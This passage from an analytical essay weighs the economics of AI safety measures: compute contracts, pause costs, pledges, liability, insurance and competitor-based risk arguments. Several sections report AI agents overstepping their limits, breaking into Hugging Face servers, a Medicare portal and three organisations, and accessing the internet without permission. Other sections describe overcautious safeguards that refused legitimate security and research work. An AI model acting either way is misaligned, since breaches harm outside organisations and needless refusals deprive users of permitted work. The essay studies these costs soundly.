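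Anthropic would not owe even the full 76% in every circumstance. It can leave the Google and Amazon contracts if the supplier seriously breaches them and doesn't fix the breach. Nscale, a data-centre company, can bill only for capacity it has delivered and Anthropic has accepted. But these exceptions depend mostly on the suppliers' failures, so Anthropic could not use them merely because it wanted to train more slowly.

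It bought so far ahead because it was running short of chips and didn't know how fast demand would grow. Amodei called this uncertainty a "cone" and said its width made mistakes hard to avoid, according to Muppidi and Huang's *Future in motion*. A company that buys too little capacity loses customers or pays more for chips at short notice, while one that buys too much still has to pay for it.

### What a pause costs when the chips are already paid for

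A developer that rents chips under a fixed contract owes the same rent whether or not it pauses a training run. The cost of the pause is therefore whatever the developer loses by putting the chips to a less valuable use, not the rent.

In a hypothetical case, a developer pays $100 million a month for chips it can't return. Serving customers with those chips would bring in $80 million a month before rent. A one-month pause makes a training run finish a month late, so the chips spend one month less serving customers.

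| Use of the chips during the pause | Gain during the pause | Loss when the run finishes late | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chips sit idle | None | $80 million | –$80 million |
| Chips serve customers | $80 million | $80 million | None |
| Chips replace short-term rentals that would cost $130 million | $130 million | $80 million | $50 million |

The $100 million rent doesn't appear in the table because no option changes it. The developer still has to count the cost of releasing the new model later, which was between $27 million and $500 million in the earlier example of a month's delay. But a manager who also counts $100 million for "wasted" chips overstates the cost of the pause.

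The third row assumes that chips are scarcer now than they will be when the run finishes. Anthropic's situation has been fairly close to this. In the third quarter of 2026 it bought $5 billion of short-term compute, which it said cost much more than long-term contracts. Muppidi and Huang report that it aims to double its computing power next year. If pausing a run freed chips that could replace these rentals, the pause would cost less than a simple count of lost training time suggests.

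It is uncertain how easily Anthropic could do this. Gan quotes the company's description of its compute as "a single, fungible pool" that it can direct to research or customers, but also cites its warning that it may end up with leased or dedicated infrastructure poorly suited to its needs. Chips in a cluster built for one enormous training run may not have the right location or connections for answering customers' questions. A developer that expects occasional pauses should consider this when it signs the contracts, since flexible chips make later safety measures cheaper.

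### Fixed bills and the need for revenue

The fixed payments cancel out when Anthropic compares the profits of two options, but it still has to earn or borrow the money to make them. It must pay $70.7 billion of its commitments in the year to September 2027. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, or about $67 billion a year at that rate, and it has other expenses. Its customers have no matching obligation to stay. Kahn (2026) draws this contrast in the headline of *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*.

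Anthropic has enough money to survive a short delay. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Founders Pocket $2B* reports that the company had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, plus a $14.8 billion credit facility. The November share sale was due to bring in roughly another $79 billion. Even the most expensive one-month delay in the earlier example would cost $500 million, less than 0.5% of the cash and investments.

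A lasting loss of customers would be much more serious. Anthropic has committed to pay $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, which averages about $117 billion a year after the first year. To meet those payments, it would need to grow a great deal, raise more money or both, so its executives have reason to worry about a delay that lets a rival take customers permanently.

Some of Anthropic's financing also becomes more expensive if revenue falls short. Under a deal from March, Anthropic may pay Broadcom for some leases by issuing up to $42 billion in notes that can convert into shares. The interest rate is normally 9% but rises to 13% if Anthropic misses certain revenue conditions, according to UA.News' *Anthropic discloses $895.4 billion in data center commitments*. On the full $42 billion, the increase would add almost $1.7 billion a year in interest. A safety measure that caused Anthropic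 to miss those conditions would therefore have a future cost that its own budget would not show.

A review should consider what the company owes whenever one option risks insolvency. If a company has $90 million and owes $100 million next month, releasing a product now for $20 million may keep it solvent, while waiting for a better product may not. The review should then include the consequences of the company failing, such as what would happen to its models and safety staff.

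Owners of a company near bankruptcy have an incentive to take risks, because they keep the gains if a gamble succeeds and leave creditors with much of the loss if it fails. Anthropic isn't close to bankruptcy, but large fixed bills would bring a developer closer to it after a bad year, when it might be most tempted to release a model too early.

### Models and training runs held back in 2026

OpenAI stopped several kinds of work in the weeks after its agents broke into Hugging Face. It first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access, then let individual jobs resume under new controls. For two weeks, it paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. On 7 August OpenAI announced that it was also pausing internal work on Astra that did not yet meet its stronger security requirements.

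OpenAI reported "great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no dollar figure. It kept its largest reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August and was still holding back some smaller experimental runs on 1 September. A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the pause and extra safety work had delayed Astra's release by "a certain number of weeks".

These decisions show that OpenAI was willing to interrupt Astra despite its past spending on the model, but not that it would have abandoned Astra if the safeguards had failed. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI said from the start of the pause that it would eventually release the model. An executive determined to recover the training costs might also have chosen a pause, since releasing an unsafe model could have led to a recall and lost the whole investment.

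Restarting the large run isn't evidence of sunk-cost bias either. If OpenAI had already built the environments and completed part of the training, finishing would cost less than starting from scratch. A careful developer would take that into account, as the invented developer did when it finished its monitor.

OpenAI's broader pause in September came after Astra's release had begun, and the company acknowledged that the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause is therefore somewhat stronger evidence that OpenAI will accept a loss, but again the company could resume the work later. Its decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, a finished or nearly finished model, looks more like giving up an investment.

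How much OpenAI loses by withholding a model depends on whether it can reuse the base model, the version that exists after pretraining but before the later training that shapes the model's behaviour. Suppose pretraining accounted for $400 million of the hypothetical model's $500 million cost. If the problem lay in the later training, the developer could keep the base model and repeat only the last $100 million of work. Withholding the first version would then waste a fifth of the spending.

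thezvi expects a 6.2 version of Astra. The name suggests a close relative of 6.1, but it doesn't establish that the two share a base model. If they do, withholding 6.1 is weaker evidence that OpenAI can walk away from past spending. If the flaw came from pretraining, reusing the base could carry it into the successor, and the developer should count that risk even though it has already paid for the base.

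Anthropic's unreleased "Model 2" is the weakest of these examples. The company told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory versions it routinely trains but doesn't intend to release. It uses the model heavily inside the company for coding, generating data and agentic work. Anthropic is therefore still getting value from what it spent, and it may have avoided the risks of public release without avoiding those of internal use.

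To detect sunk-cost bias, an outsider would need to compare two models from the same developer with similar prospects and risks but very different training costs. If the developer released the more expensive model and withheld the cheaper one, past spending would be a likely reason. Developers don't publish enough about their models to make this comparison, and each has withheld only a few.

A developer can guard against the bias without knowing how common it is. Staw's results suggest that release decisions should involve people who didn't approve the training budget. The developer could also show those people the estimates of future revenue, cost and harm but not the amount already spent. This would hide some useful information, such as how hard earlier problems had been to fix, but the developer could provide that separately.

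### OpenAI's pledge of 20% of its compute

A promise differs from a sunk cost because the developer can still choose whether to keep it. Suppose a developer promised compute to safety research and now thinks the research is worth $70 million, while customers would pay $100 million for the same compute. Breaking the promise would gain the developer $30 million, before counting the consequences. But if researchers would leave as a result and replacing them would cost $40 million, the developer should keep the promise. Many people would add that the developer has a duty to keep a promise even when breaking it would be profitable.

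In July 2023 OpenAI created a safety research team and pledged it 20% of the compute the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. Readers could easily mistake this for 20% of all OpenAI's compute, and even careful readers could interpret the pledge in more than one way.

The difference between the interpretations is large when compute is growing quickly. In the table below, a developer triples its stock of chips every year, so it has 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 chips in years one to four. This gives a total of 4,000 chip-years, where a chip-year is one chip running for a year.

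| Interpretation | Chip-years for safety | Share of four-year total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fifth of all compute every year | 800 | 20% |
| A fifth of the original chips, for all four years | 80 | 2% |
| A fifth of one year's use of the original chips, spread over four years | 20 | 0.5% |

OpenAI's wording fits the second or third row, not the first. Keeping the pledge therefore took a smaller share of the company's total compute as the company grew. It might have been a major burden in 2023 and a minor one by 2026.

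The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken "a backseat to shiny products". Kahn reported in Fortune that month, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly refused the team's requests for chips and that the team had never come close to receiving 20%.

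That is fairly strong evidence that OpenAI wasn't giving the team what its members expected, but it doesn't prove that OpenAI broke the pledge as written. The four years run until July 2027, and the company could count safety research by other groups. Because the pledge didn't say how much compute the team should receive in any year, the company could easily postpone the largest allocations while newer products needed the same chips.

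OpenAI could still settle the matter by publishing how much compute it had secured in July 2023 and how much it has since used for this research. The 2023 amount is so small by current standards that the disclosure should reveal little of commercial value. Even if OpenAI has used the promised amount by now, the delay matters because research in 2023 and 2024 could have informed the safeguards for every later model.

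Amodei made a broader promise after Anthropic's share sale in November. He said the company would pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is necessary" to be confident that its systems were safe, and would not yield to business pressure, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. Yet thezvi concludes from the prospectus that Anthropic won't pace frontier development on its own beyond admitting outside evaluators. Anthropic's decision in February to drop its earlier pause commitment is another reason for caution. The promise is also less specific than OpenAI's pledge, which included a percentage and a period, because Anthropic can decide for itself how confident it needs to be and how long to take.

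## Costs that fall on users and outsiders

A developer that does too little about safety can harm people who have no dealings with it. Its safety measures can also burden people who never asked for them, as when a filter blocks a biologist's legitimate work. A developer that looks only at its own finances will overlook most of these third-party costs.

### The private version of the rule

The basic rule counts harm to everyone. A developer that cared only about its own money would adopt a measure if

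(fall in probability of harm × size of harm × developer's share of the harm) + its own other benefits > its own forward cost

Suppose the developer expects to pay for 20% of the $10 billion harm in the running example. The full monitor is then worth $20 million a year to the developer but costs $40 million, so the developer rejects it. Society loses a net benefit of $60 million.

The same developer would still buy the small monitor, which costs $10 million and saves it $16 million a year. The small monitor is also best for society, so a selfish developer offered both versions happens to make the right choice, as long as its share of the harm is at least 12.5%. In general, a selfish developer will adopt cheap measures even if it bears little of the harm, but will reject expensive ones such as long delays.

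Companies write prospectuses for investors, so they describe harm to the public mainly as a danger to the business. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* quotes Anthropic's warning that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could bring a public backlash and sweeping regulation. One developer's accident can therefore cost its rivals money too, and that developer has no financial reason to consider their losses.

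### Who paid in 2026

| Who was harmed | Known loss | Compensation | Main unknown |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hugging Face | Exposure of private code, credentials and customer datasets, plus repairs | None found | Cost of the repairs |
| Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models | Unauthorised access to their systems | None found | Almost everything else |
| Services Australia, which runs Medicare | Exposure of non-public data and program files, plus staff time | An apology, but no payment found | Cost of the government's response |

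OpenAI's agents could run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The agents also reached five customer datasets, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (2026), so the harm extended to Hugging Face's customers. Dubach adds that Hugging Face found no unauthorised change in the software it shipped.

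Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials, and brought in outside forensic specialists while its teams worked around the clock. The company also advised users to replace their access tokens, which takes each of them a little time that nobody will record as part of the incident's damage.

Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million of computing power and a full record of what the agents did. He wanted developers and researchers in general to use the computing power to build security tools, so the sum isn't an estimate of Hugging Face's losses. OpenAI had not publicly agreed to either request when *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (Jacobs, 2026) reported them.

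Much less is public about the three organisations whose breaches Anthropic disclosed in July. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), malicious software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. There appears to be no published figure for what the organisations lost or spent on repairs. Companies often prefer not to discuss a break-in, so the losses may still have been significant.

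The Australian case is better documented because the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics portal on 19 June, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records, personal information or credentials. Most of the known cost is therefore the work of responding, which Australian taxpayers paid for. Security staff had to confirm the flaw and strengthen the system, the government set up a task force, and its agencies carried out a rapid review.

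OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August but didn't notify Services Australia until 10 September, 29 days later and 83 days after the breach. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry and said the company would notify affected parties immediately in future, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

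OpenAI also deserves credit for revealing a flaw that criminals might have used. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have been discovered if OpenAI hadn't reported it. But the delay reduced that benefit, because the agency could otherwise have started its repairs 29 days earlier.

OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. OpenAI said it was spending more than $500,000 a day to search its records for other incidents, so the developer bears some of the cost of its accidents. The organisations also have to investigate. If 100 of them spent $100,000 each, the total would be $10 million, about what OpenAI's review costs in 20 days.

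Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should invest more in protecting their websites. This is reasonable because criminals can use AI agents too, but it moves part of the cost of prevention to the people at risk. One way to divide the work is to assign it to whoever can prevent a given harm most cheaply. A developer can control its own agents for much less than thousands of websites would spend defending against them. Websites may have to do more themselves against criminals who use many different models.

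### Legitimate work that safeguards block

The Hugging Face break-in also shows how a safeguard can burden an outsider. When the company tried to analyse records of the attack with commercial AI models, the models' safeguards couldn't tell an investigator from an attacker, so they blocked the company's requests. Hugging Face instead ran the analysis on its own machines with GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download.

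Hugging Face said this was not an argument against safety measures on commercial models. It advised other defenders to test a model they can run themselves before they need it. A company that works with AI every day can do that fairly easily, but a hospital or small business may have neither the chips nor the staff.

An average refusal rate can hide this kind of burden. Anthropic's newer classifiers refuse about 500 in a million harmless requests, or 0.05%. If 2,000 of those million requests came from virologists, and 400 of the refusals were among them, virologists would have a fifth of their harmless requests refused. A developer would need to measure refusals by type of work to notice this.

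Suppose the full monitor in the running example costs users $50 million a year in blocked work, waiting and paperwork. Society's net benefit then falls from $60 million to $10 million. The monitor is still worth running, but a modest error in estimating either the benefit or the burden could reverse that. The small monitor checks fewer requests, so it might cost users only $10 million, which would leave a net benefit of $60 million. But much of that burden could still fall on researchers, because their ordinary questions are among those that look most suspicious.

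A developer's private calculation includes a safety measure's costs to users only if those users leave or pay less. A developer can therefore adopt too many safety measures as well as too few. It might choose a filter that costs it $1 million and users $50 million over one that costs it $10 million and users nothing, even if both prevent the same harm.

### Data kept for monitoring

A developer may need to store users' prompts and the model's answers to catch misuse that is visible only across several conversations. This burdens even users whose requests the model never refuses. Law firms and hospitals, for example, have duties of confidentiality and may be unable to use a model if its developer stores their text.

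Anthropic's prospectus discusses the data retention problem for its Fable model. To explain why the company's growth slowed in the third quarter of 2026, thezvi cites Fable's "data retention issues", unpopular Claude models and a strong rival. Because he gives several causes, the slowdown doesn't show how many customers objected to Anthropic storing their data, but it suggests that retention can reduce the developer's sales as well as its customers' privacy.

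Hugging Face saw a benefit in running GLM-5.2 itself, because the attack data and the stolen credentials in it never left the company's systems.

Stored data can also leak. If retention creates a 1% yearly chance of a leak that would cost people $500 million, its expected cost is $5 million a year. Some of that cost would fall on patients or clients who are named in a customer's prompts and may not know that the customer uses AI. The developer could reduce the risk by storing only suspicious conversations or by deleting other conversations sooner, but it might then miss an attack spread over several weeks.

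### Access, price and delay

Developers can avoid refusing some legitimate users by verifying who they are. Anthropic says it uses "trusted access programs" alongside its safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). Such a programme can give a known security team help that a model would refuse to give an unknown user.

Identity checks are easiest for people at established institutions. A university researcher can usually provide an official email address and a supervisor's name, while an independent researcher may have neither. Approval may also take days, so a company that wants immediate access when it discovers an attack has to apply in advance.

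Users may also pay for safety through higher prices. If running a model accounts for half its price and monitoring adds 20% to that running cost, a developer that passed on the whole increase would raise the price by 10%. In a competitive market, the developer might have to absorb some of the increase, and its stockholders would then share the cost with users.

Delay can also harm people who aren't customers, such as the patients in the earlier example who waited longer for a new treatment. A developer should count both these people and those whom the delay would save from a catastrophe, even though both groups are hard to identify.

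### Who had a say

Large business customers have some influence over safety measures because they can negotiate or switch providers. Users of free chatbots have less, and outsiders can have none. For example, the staff of Services Australia had no say in whether OpenAI should run the agent that broke into their portal, and a patient whose doctor uses Claude has no say in how long Anthropic keeps the records.

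People also need information to have a say. The New Republic points out that Anthropic told investors that regular use of its product could affect mental health and cognitive development in ways that are "not yet fully understood". The magazine argues that users deserve the same warning.

A measure passes the usual cost-benefit test if the people who gain from it could compensate those who lose and still be better off, whether or not the losers consent. In the example, people protected by the full monitor gain $100 million, so they could cover the developer's $40 million cost and pay users $50 million. But nobody collects or distributes that money, so the users remain worse off.

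How a burden is distributed matters even when the total is the same. A $50 million burden could mean that 50 million people each lose time worth $1, or that 5,000 researchers each lose work worth $10,000. The researchers have a much stronger claim to compensation or an exemption.

A developer could reduce users' losses by consulting them before it sets a filter and by reviewing blocked requests quickly. If a $5 million appeals team cut those losses from $50 million to $20 million, society would gain a net $25 million. The developer itself would gain only if the customers it kept and any savings elsewhere were worth more than $5 million to it.

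### Negligence and strict liability

Courts can increase the developer's share of the harm by making it compensate victims. Under negligence law, a company generally has to pay if it caused harm by failing to take reasonable care. In *United States v. Carroll Towing Co.* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose and sank, Judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable care as a formula. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

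burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of harm

The right-hand side has to be the harm that the precaution would prevent, since few precautions eliminate a risk. A developer with no monitor would be negligent because it could have spent $40 million to prevent $100 million of expected harm. If the court also counted the $50 million burden on users, the total would be $90 million, just under the harm prevented, and the developer would still be negligent. A developer that already had the small monitor would not be negligent for refusing the upgrade, which costs $30 million and prevents only $20 million of expected harm.

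The Hand formula may help judge OpenAI's decisions before the Hugging Face breach. Axios reports that a security tool alerted the company to suspicious activity by its agents on 27 June, and that staff decided not to stop the evaluation. Another internal team had seen agents access the internet without permission a month earlier. OpenAI later acknowledged that it could have responded earlier to some of these signals.

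Stopping one evaluation for a few days would probably have been a small burden compared with the harm it might have prevented. But OpenAI's staff didn't know on 27 June what would happen in July, and a court should consider how many similar alerts turned out to be harmless. A victim would also have to prove that stopping the evaluation would have prevented its loss.

OpenAI faces at least one lawsuit claiming that it is responsible for its agents' conduct. The company says the case is without merit, according to *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026). A court order to stop the hacking would protect future victims but wouldn't pay for the damage already done. Alabama's attorney general has also subpoenaed OpenAI, and Australia's government is considering whether the Medicare breach violated its laws.

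Under strict liability, a developer pays for the harm it causes, no matter how careful it was. A court therefore does not have to decide which safeguards were reasonable, a difficult judgment in an industry with few agreed standards. The developer would choose the small monitor because it has the lowest total cost.

| Option | Cost of monitor | Expected compensation | Total cost to developer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
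| No monitor | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| Checks only the riskiest requests | $10 million | $120 million | $130 million |
| Checks all requests | $40 million | $100 million | $140 million |

Under negligence law, the developer would choose the same monitor but owe nothing for the remaining $120 million of expected harm. It might therefore run a model whose total benefits are only $100 million a year. Strict liability would discourage this because the developer would have to pay for that harm.

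Strict liability can also discourage developers from releasing beneficial models, because they pay for the harm to outsiders without earning the full value of the benefits. Suppose the model is worth $500 million a year to society, but the developer earns only $100 million of that, and the monitor and compensation would cost it $130 million. The developer would withhold the model, and society would lose a net benefit of $370 million.

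Neither rule works well if victims don't know what happened. If they discover and prove only a quarter of the harm, a developer that is legally responsible for all of it will expect to pay for only that quarter. It would then value the full monitor at $25 million and reject it. Prompt disclosure therefore matters for compensation as well as security. The New Republic notes that California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, and that New York will require it within 72 hours. But a report to a state government doesn't necessarily reach the victim, and neither law was written for the slower harms to ordinary users that the magazine describes.

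### Losses larger than the company's assets

A company can't pay more than it has, so liability has an upper limit even if courts always reach the right decision. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has $100 billion in assets. The table shows the value of a measure that reduces the chance of harm by one percentage point.

| Size of harm | Value to society | Value to developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
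| $10 billion | $100 million | $100 million |
| $1 trillion | $10 billion | $1 billion |
| $20 trillion | $200 billion | $1 billion |

The developer would still buy a $40 million monitor in every row. But it would reject a $5 billion delay, even in the last two rows, where society would gain from it. Liability can therefore give a developer enough reason to take cheap precautions against enormous harms but too little reason to take expensive ones.

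Anthropic had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June and expected roughly $79 billion more from its share sale. Together, these could cover only about 1% of a $20 trillion harm, the rough cost of COVID-19 used earlier. Its stockholders have more to lose, since the sale valued the company at $1.5 trillion, and fear of losing that value could make them support more safety spending. But victims couldn't count on that value for compensation, because a company responsible for a pandemic would be worth much less afterwards.

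Payment becomes irrelevant in the worst case. As thezvi observes, Anthropic's stock and its bonds would perform identically if AI killed everyone.

The law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, which exceed the victim's loss, for smaller incidents that could have become uninsurable disasters. Suppose a break-in costs its victim $10 million, but one in 10,000 such break-ins would cause $1 trillion of harm. A developer with $100 billion could not pay the other $900 billion. Dividing that shortfall by 10,000 gives $90 million in punitive damages for each small break-in.

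This would make the developer pay for the risk while it still could. However, the charge depends on what share of small break-ins would become disasters, which nobody knows. If the share were one in 100, the charge would be $9 billion, or 900 times the victim's loss. US courts rarely allow punitive damages of ten or more times the actual loss, so legislators might have to change the law before courts could impose charges that large.

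### Insurance

Insurance can provide money that the developer doesn't have. An insurer can also charge less for a safer model, which gives the developer a reason to reduce risk every year instead of waiting for a lawsuit. But the discount depends on the amount of cover. If a full monitor reduces the chance of a claim from 2% to 1%, the expected payout on a $300 million policy falls by $3 million a year. A developer that considered only its premiums would need $4 billion of cover before the saving justified the $40 million monitor.

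OpenAI had only about $300 million of insurance cover for emerging AI risks by October 2025, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. That would pay for about 3% of the $10 billion harm. OpenAI was also considering self-insurance, which means setting aside its own money for claims. This could help it pay a moderate claim quickly but wouldn't increase its total assets.

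Anthropic warns in its IPO prospectus that any single insurer, and potentially the whole insurance industry, may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident, CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. The company also warns that it may be unable to buy insurance for some AI-related liabilities on reasonable terms or at all, according to The National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. Its stockholders would then bear the uninsured losses until the company ran out of money, and victims would bear the rest.

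Insurers are also limiting their exposure to smaller AI risks. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in business liability policies across 49 US states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. The number of filings doesn't show how many companies have lost cover. Some specialised AI policies cover only a named model used for its declared purpose, while others exclude systems whose behaviour the customer can't explain. The second kind might not help much with a frontier model.

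Ordinary incidents may still be insurable. Bloomberg Law gives the examples of an agent making unauthorised transactions and an AI-enabled attack spreading through a shared supplier. Insurers could learn to price such risks as claims accumulate, much as they have with other cyberattacks, but they can't build up a similar record of civilisation-wide disasters.

### Taxes and compensation funds

A government could instead tax the harm that a developer is expected to impose on outsiders. The developer in the example already expects to bear 20% of the harm, so the tax would cover the other 80%. Without a monitor, the tax would be $160 million a year. The full monitor would halve the tax, saving the developer $80 million, and would also save it $20 million of the harm it bears itself. The developer would then gain $100 million from the monitor, the same as society. But the tax authority would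 have to know that the monitor had halved the risk, and the reduction in risk is the hardest number in the review to estimate.

A measurable quantity is easier to tax, but taxing it can create the wrong incentive. A tax on compute would encourage developers to use less of it for every purpose, including safety. If a developer owed $100 million in tax and monitoring increased its taxable compute by 10%, it would owe another $10 million. The government could exempt compute used for safety, but would then have to stop companies from relabelling other work as safety work.

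In *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, Faivre and Cen (2026) argue that taxes can also pay for public oversight and share AI's gains with people who bear its costs. They suggest, for example, that taxes on data centres' use of electricity or water could help residents whose bills have risen. Utilities already measure this use, so it is much easier to tax than the chance of a pandemic. They warn that companies might move work to places with lower taxes or pass the cost on to the people the tax was meant to help. They also think some harms, such as loss of privacy and discrimination, may be poorly suited to taxation.

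Taxes have one advantage over liability when the possible loss exceeds a company's assets, because the government collects the money before the disaster. A 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a $20 trillion harm has an expected cost of $20 billion a year. A tax of that size would be very heavy for a company with Anthropic's revenue of about $67 billion a year, but the company could pay it, whereas it could not pay $20 trillion in damages. If the true chance were 1 in 100,000, the right tax would be $200 million a year.

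Even the heavier tax would take 1,000 years to raise $20 trillion. If the disaster came sooner, the government would have to borrow or leave many victims without full compensation. If it had spent the revenue on inspectors and schools, it would have no fund. Those could still be good uses of the money, especially if better inspection prevented the disaster.

Developers could also share responsibility for compensation. US nuclear law requires reactor operators to contribute to a common pool if the damage from an accident at one reactor exceeds its private insurance. Five AI developers that could each pay $200 billion could together pay $1 trillion. That would cover many disasters that would bankrupt one of them, but only 5% of a $20 trillion harm. The nuclear law also limits the industry's total liability, so victims of a large enough accident would depend on Congress for further help.

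## Counting what competitors would do anyway

A safety measure deserves credit only for reducing total harm, so its value depends on what other developers do. Suppose the full monitor stops people from doing $100 million of expected harm a year with the developer's model, but half of that harm would happen anyway because they would switch to a rival's model. The monitor then prevents only $50 million of expected harm a year. Since it still costs $40 million, its net benefit falls from $60 million to $10 million.

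| Share of the prevented harm that rivals' models would cause anyway | Net benefit of checking only the riskiest requests | Net benefit of checking all requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | $70 million | $60 million |
| 50% | $30 million | $10 million |
| 80% | $6 million | –$20 million |
| 90% | –$2 million | –$30 million |

This reduction applies only to harm that would move to a rival. Someone who wants help with a weapon can try another company's model. But if a monitor stops the developer's own agent from breaking into a hospital's network, no rival's agent will break in instead. Rivals may have other accidents, but the monitor doesn't affect those, so they don't reduce its value. A developer that cites careless rivals to excuse a missing safeguard therefore has to show that the harm it would prevent would move to them.

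A developer that leaves out the harm competitors would cause anyway must also leave out the benefits they would supply anyway. The model in the running example brings benefits of $500 million a year and, without a monitor, expected harm of $200 million. If competitors would supply 90% of those benefits and cause half of that harm anyway, releasing the model adds $50 million of benefits and $100 million of harm, a net loss of $50 million. A developer that counted all the benefits but only the added harm would report a gain of $400 million.

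A baseline that shifts as competitors release new models can also hide a gradual increase in risk. If ten new models each add 0.1 percentage points to the yearly chance of harm, each looks almost harmless compared with the one before, but together they add one percentage point. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework partly avoids this problem. Its "High" threshold for biological and chemical weapons compares the help a model gives a novice with the tools available in 2021, however capable rivals' models have become since. But the company's Safety Advisory Group considers the risk from rivals' models when it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

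### The marginal-risk argument

A developer can also use rivals' conduct to defend building a dangerous model in the first place. The argument goes like this:

1. Other developers will build similar systems.
2. Our restraint will not slow them down.
3. Our presence at the frontier lowers the total risk.
4. So we should go ahead.

Anthropic made a version of this argument when it gave up its unilateral limit, though its policy gives little evidence for the premises.

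Other developers will probably build similar systems. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* cites the AI Futures Project's judgement that the leading country is four to eight months ahead of its closest rival. If the leader stopped, the rival would need about a year to catch up. The best objection to counting what competitors would do anyway is that a year's delay reduces harm even if the rival then builds the same system. If the system would cause $200 million of expected harm a year, starting a year later avoids that amount. The leader's own work also helps its rivals catch up.

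The claim that restraint won't slow rivals is much less certain. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) extends its single-developer model to three competing labs. In the baseline, the other two labs don't respond when one slows down slightly, and they only partly match it when it slows down a lot. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) presents a more hopeful model. According to UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, if one company can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down as well.

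Gan's result that rivals don't respond to a small slowdown depends on setting the prize for winning at exactly three times the value each lab keeps regardless of who wins. With three labs, rivals would slow down too if that ratio were higher and speed up if it were lower.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that players in a simplified race were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their opponent had made one. If executives behave similarly, one company's restraint could encourage restraint in others, but a laboratory game is weak evidence about companies with billions of dollars at stake.

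Anthropic argues that its presence lowers total risk because it makes safeguards cheaper and informs the world about AI more credibly. The strongest objection is that another competitor makes everyone else hurry. In Gan's model, going from two racing labs to three raises the chance of catastrophe from 53% to 75%, even though he assumes that an extra lab adds no danger if everyone's speed stays the same. But his labs are identical, so the model can't show what happens when the extra lab is unusually careful. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can improve matters in some circumstances. Anthropic's effect therefore depends on whether it behaves more like that project or like another racing lab.

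Even if all three premises are true, they don't justify every decision to go ahead, because the harm the company itself adds could still exceed the benefits it adds. A reason to stay at the frontier also doesn't justify staying there without a $10 million monitor.

### When every developer reasons this way

Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models, and anyone blocked by one can use another. Each developer could buy the small monitor for $10 million a year.

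| Developers with the monitor | Total cost of monitors | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | $0 | $200 million | $200 million |
| One | $10 million | $200 million | $210 million |
| Four | $40 million | $200 million | $240 million |
| Five | $50 million | $120 million | $170 million |

When no developer has a monitor, each can correctly say that buying one would achieve nothing. If they all act on this, society is $30 million a year worse off than if each had bought one.

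Once four developers have monitors, the fifth can prevent $80 million of harm by buying one for $10 million. A developer that counted harm to everyone would buy a monitor if it trusted the others to do the same, so conditional promises might be enough. A developer that expected to pay for only 10% of the harm would save $8 million, so it would refuse even if all the others had monitors. It would buy one only if a law required it or its liability increased.

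Countries can make the same mistake with much larger risks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if the alternative were falling behind a rival. If several powers did this, it would be "global Russian roulette". If three powers each took an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one would lose control is about 27%. A government that considered 10% acceptable might well reject 27%, but if it looked only at its own programme, it would leave out the risk from the other two.

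### What Anthropic and OpenAI have promised

Version 3.1 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra analysis when two conditions hold: the company finds that the industry's total risk is high, and it relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead. It must then explain:

- how its models and safeguards compare with those of relevant competitors
- how that comparison affected its risk assessment
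- what benefits come from keeping its models or advancing the frontier
- what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation.

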